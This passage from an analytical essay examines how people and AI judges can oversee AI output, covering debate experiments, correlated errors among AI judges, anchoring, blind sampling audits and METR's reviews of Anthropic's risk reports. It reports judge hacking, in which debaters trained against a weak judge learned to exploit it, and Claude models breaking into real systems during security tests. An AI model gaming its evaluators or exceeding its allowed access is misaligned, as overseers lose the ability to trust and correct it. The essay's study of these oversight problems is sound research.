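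| Approval of dangerous commands | 1,053 testers | No; paid testers with nothing at risk | The researchers chose the dangerous command |
| Cigna's denials | More than 300,000 claims | Yes | Appeals, which few patients make |
| MASAI screening trial | 105,934 women | Yes | Cancers found at screening or in the next two years |

Screening programmes can count interval cancers, but a software fault may stay hidden for years, and nobody has to report it when it surfaces. The code-review study therefore provides much stronger evidence for the fall in the share of work that people reviewed than for what the company lost as a result.

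A company could find out more by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of pull requests that were approved without comment, without telling them when the code was written or who approved it. Samples of 1,000 from before the target and 1,000 from after it would probably be enough to show whether the share with serious faults had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours, or about three months of one engineer's time, and none of that work would count towards a target for merged pull requests.

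## What the evidence implies for scalable oversight

AI already produces more code than software reviewers can properly examine, which is the kind of problem that researchers on scalable oversight want to solve. Most proposed methods give people more AI output to help them judge, such as a second system's arguments against the first, a list of its mistakes or a grade for its work. This can improve people's judgment, but it can also mean that nobody forms their own opinion.

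### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. The judge does not need to know how to answer the question unaided, and the basic method does not require them to try before they read the arguments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) added that step. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. This is a second-reader design in which the AI supplies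 arguments instead of marks on an image.

Participants were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Another group took part in consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one assigned answer, whether true or false. That group's accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people and the consultancy group 80. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be a return to chance. The groups finished nine percentage points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. Consultancy may also deserve a fairer test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that consultancy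 can look artificially weak when the AI has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Because everyone answered before seeing any arguments, the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped.

Other results could help an organisation decide how to use its judges. When participants reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate, they were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall, so a company could send the less confident verdicts to someone else. Combining separate verdicts also seems to work better than discussing them. A confidence-weighted vote of participants' answers was right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Group discussion after the debate left individual accuracy almost unchanged, at about 62 per cent. But 600 words of debate take two or three minutes to read, so five voters would together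 spend more than ten minutes on each question.

A company could save that time by letting a cheaper AI judge the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Evidence that debate helps human judges is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help an AI that replaces them.

### Critiques and automatic grades

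AI-written critiques are simpler. One AI produces an answer, and another (or the same one) lists the answer's faults. A person reads both and decides whether to accept the answer. Showing the answer and the critique together is concurrent reading, which carries a similar risk because a reviewer may check the listed faults and look less hard for others.

Suppose a lawyer has to approve a 20-page memo written by an AI. Researching the question before opening the memo might take two days. Reading the memo and recording a verdict before opening a critique of it might take an hour, and reading the two side by side might take 20 minutes. Only the first method gives the lawyer an answer formed without AI. The second at least shows which faults the lawyer found alone, and it resembles the German safety net, which alerted radiologists only after they had judged a case normal.

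With an AI evaluator, people may write only the instructions or marking scheme, while a language model scores every output. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), developers use such scores to grade benchmarks, filter training data and reward models during training.

| Method | Does a person judge before seeing AI output? | How an organisation could add an independent judgment |
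|---|---|---|
| Debate | Not in the basic method | The judge answers the question before reading the arguments |
| Critique | Usually not | The reviewer solves the task first or, more cheaply, grades the answer before opening the critique |
| AI evaluator | No | People grade a sample without seeing the AI's scores |

### How far the comparison with mammography goes

People who oversee AI work under much the same pressures as screening readers. Serious errors are rare, the work is repetitive, the people who can do it are expensive, and managers want more of it done. At the software company with the output target, human review did not keep up. The screening evidence on workload and incentives is therefore probably relevant to AI oversight, but the evidence that screening can safely use fewer human judgments is harder to transfer.

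Much of that evidence exists because missed cancers usually come to light, but a mistaken policy analysis may never produce an event that anyone traces back to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. A false reference can look exactly like a real one, so even a careful reader has to search the literature to spot it. An overseer may therefore need separate evidence as well as a separate opinion.

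Unlike tumours, an AI system's errors can also become harder to see in response to what evaluators overlook, because developers train systems on evaluators' verdicts. Training rewards whatever the evaluator accepts, including convincing mistakes. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. As training removes the errors an evaluator can detect, the remaining errors are increasingly ones the evaluator misses. A developer could guard against this by reserving some human verdicts for testing.

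Finally, radiologists can read a mammogram without help, but most participants in the debate experiment could not answer their questions. A first answer is of little use if the person is guessing. A coin toss is independent of the AI, but it would disagree with half of the AI's correct answers as well as half of its errors.

### When people cannot solve the task

People who cannot solve a whole problem may still be able to check parts of the solution. They might recalculate one figure in a long analysis before looking at the AI's result, so that their judgment of that figure is independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly.

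A hypothetical example shows why the person's care matters so much. Suppose a false argument has a 50 per cent chance of passing each check, and the results are independent. Someone who performs ten checks correctly will accept the argument about once in 1,000 attempts. If they are tired and overlook half of the failures, the argument has a 75 per cent chance of passing each check, and they will accept it about once in 18 attempts.

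Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an AI agent can take between checks. If each step is correct with probability p when all earlier steps were correct, the chance that L steps in a row are correct is p to the power L. This chance stays above one-half for up to 13 steps when p is 0.95, and up to 68 when p is 0.99. A company can therefore check less often as agents improve, but each check will cover more work that the person checking has not followed. Li and colleagues would also place a check before any irreversible action, regardless of the calculation.

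Another possibility is for people to decide what a good answer must contain and let AI look for it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a prototype for evaluating AI-written reports:

1. An expert reads several reports in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one. They highlight important passages or write notes.
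2. The expert classes each point as something a report must have, should have or should avoid.
3. An AI rewrites each point as a standard question, which the expert can edit. For example, a note about crime linked to the popularity of avocados becomes a question about how rising demand contributed to crime in Mexico.
4. The AI shows which reports the question would match, so the expert can correct a question that is too broad or too narrow.
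5. The AI checks every report against the full list, and the expert inspects the resulting scores.

The expert thus sets the standard before seeing any AI verdict, and can reuse it for thousands of reports. But the expert has already seen the AI's reports, and may not think to ask for an important fact that every system leaves out. Listing the essentials before opening any report could reduce this risk, although Dietz points out that people find it hard to write a complete list without examples. The paper describes the tool but does not test whether it makes evaluations more accurate.

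### Using an AI as the second judge

An AI can also provide the second judgment, at a small fraction of the price of a person's. The joint-miss formula used for two radiologists also shows whether the AI's judgment adds anything. Gorbett and colleagues applied it to pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true, measuring how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement.

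Pairs of models from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent of false statements, hardly fewer than the 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family, although companies often assume that models from different developers will make different mistakes. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, at 0.26 compared with 0.36 within the same family. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

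The formula explains why. The table uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, but the error rates are invented. The first judge accepts 20 per cent of false statements.

| Second judge | False statements it accepts | Error correlation | False statements both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
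| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

Choosing a judge from a different model family helps as much as a modest gain in accuracy, but most of that benefit is lost if the new judge is modestly less accurate. Adding judges does not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

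Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI judge, called a decision model. Some of those may not be errors, since the human graders who set the standard sometimes disagreed with each other.

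A company can find some shared errors without human help. For example, it can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake. But if both answer yes only to the second question, their answers are consistent and wrong, and the company cannot distinguish this from correct agreement unless someone knows the right answer.

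AI judges also need to work without seeing one another's judgments. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the researchers also told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed texts 22 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 14 points less often.

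The researchers also used 441 real marketing messages that people had classified under a company's rules. An older AI had misclassified 222 of them. Seeing the wrong label almost halved the share of these errors that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 21.6 per cent when it saw no label to 11.3 per cent. The researchers assigned false labels to other messages. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, but it switched 17 of them, or 10 per cent, to the false label when it saw one.

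Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts helped with the messages but not in a separate test on text scores. Leaving the earlier verdict out is the sure remedy, and it costs nothing. This is easier to arrange with AI judges than with people, because an AI judge sees only what it is given and a company can start each judgment with no memory of the last. The tested models are now old, and one barely reacted to the earlier scores, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain. Hiding the scores would be sensible even if the effect were small.

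### What 3,000 blind judgments can show

A company that cannot afford to have people judge everything can still have them judge a random sample without seeing any AI verdict. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a certain kind of fault. The chance that a randomly chosen output is free of it is 0.999, and the chance that n of them all are is 0.999 to the power n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault, the company needs this figure to be 5 per cent:

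n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

At ten minutes each, a sample of 3,000 human judgments takes 500 hours. The sample needs to be about the same size whether the AI produces 100,000 outputs or 100 million, so sampling takes much less time than universal double reading. Having a person judge each of a million outputs would take about 167,000 hours.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault they come across. The NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment did not, and they did worse when they could see the AI's marks. If auditors noticed faults at the same rates as those readers, the sample would have to be larger:

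| Chance that the auditor notices a fault | Judgments needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 500 |
| 71% (AI's verdict hidden) | 4,200 | 700 |
| 39% (AI's verdict visible) | 7,700 | 1,280 |

Results from mammography readers may not apply well to other auditors, but the table shows how blind judging can save money. The audit with visible verdicts would be cheaper only if blind judging made each judgment take more than 80 per cent longer. Auditors will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 2 per cent of sound outputs, 3,000 judgments will produce about 60 false alarms alongside three real faults, and someone will have to tell them apart.

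Sampling works best for faults that an AI repeats, because once an auditor has found one instance, engineers can search for the others and correct the cause. Sampling has almost no chance of catching a single disastrous error. If one output in a million would cause a catastrophe, a sample of 3,000 from that million has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Even if the sample does include it, the auditor may see it too late unless the company holds back the sampled outputs until someone has judged them.

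Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an AI-run search can miss relevant evidence. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An AI-run search for transcripts with possible internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the incidents, but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth in August, after coming across the missed set while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

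The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. The only serious incidents it found were the same four. If each incident occupied one transcript, people would have had to read a random half of the 481 million for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, so only a machine could do this search. But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and may share their blind spots. A human audit could do little to rule that out, because even if people read 3,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found nothing serious, about 9,000 serious cases could remain.

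A person has to judge actions that nobody can undo before they take effect. If 1 per cent of a million outputs are irreversible, judging them all at ten minutes each takes about 1,700 hours. Adding a 500-hour random sample brings the total to 1.3 per cent of the time needed to judge every output. The random sample should include outputs that the AI has classed as harmless.

### Three positions on keeping people

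Some people would use rules to require independent human judgment. They can argue that an organisation needs separate human verdicts to learn when it can safely do without them, and that people who stop judging may lose the ability. Competitive pressure also makes voluntary commitments fragile. But people can comply with a rule without exercising judgment, as happens when someone signs an insurance denial without reading it. A universal rule would also take up scarce experts' time on outputs that AI already handles better than they do.

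Others would replace people wherever outcomes do not suffer. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports that Eric Topol, a physician, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher, want radiologists and AI to have separate roles, with AI handling some cases alone. Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Topol and Rajpurkar make their proposal conditional on clinical trials and openly shared results. That condition is reasonable in screening, where MASAI shows that a programme can meet it. Where errors stay hidden, an organisation may be unable to show that outcomes have not suffered, which makes the case for replacement much weaker.

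The remaining option is to reserve human judgment for random samples and high-stakes cases. Li and colleagues come close to this view. Despite their paper's title, they accept automation of routine checks and insist on human judgment mainly for setting and revising an AI system's goals. This option seems the best use of limited expert time when most outputs are reversible. But no delivery depends on these human checks, so a manager under pressure to cut costs can cancel them without anyone downstream noticing. A rule requiring a company to complete and report 3,000 blind judgments a year could help. It would be easier to enforce than a rule requiring care over a million outputs, because an inspector can check time stamps and re-judge a few cases.

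### METR's reviews of Anthropic

One of the highest-stakes uses of human judgment is deciding whether a model is safe to use, since a single decision covers everything the model later does. Anthropic argues in published reports that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR reviewed several of these reports in 2026. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March.

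METR's review in May shows what an outside judge can add. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and its answer options too coarse, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed after seeing later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also published its original review next to a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so anyone can see what it thought before the company responded.

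Unlike a blind second reader, METR's reviewers started from Anthropic's argument and conclusion, which could have anchored them. The company also controlled much of what they saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not use that right, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but even an unused veto gives reviewers who want their work published a reason to be gentle.

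METR had much better access in November, when it studied extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a private version of the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on hidden evidence, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

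In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Although these ties do not show that METR got anything wrong, they are a reason to want several outside judges with different backgrounds, just as a clinic would want readers who miss different cancers.

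Anthropic has also used an AI to judge the same question. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude can check whether an argument is consistent, but it is a strange choice of independent judge when the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

Independence would not be enough even if METR had full access and legal authority. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Radiologists learn from thousands of images with known outcomes, but METR has no such collection because no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these reports are about.
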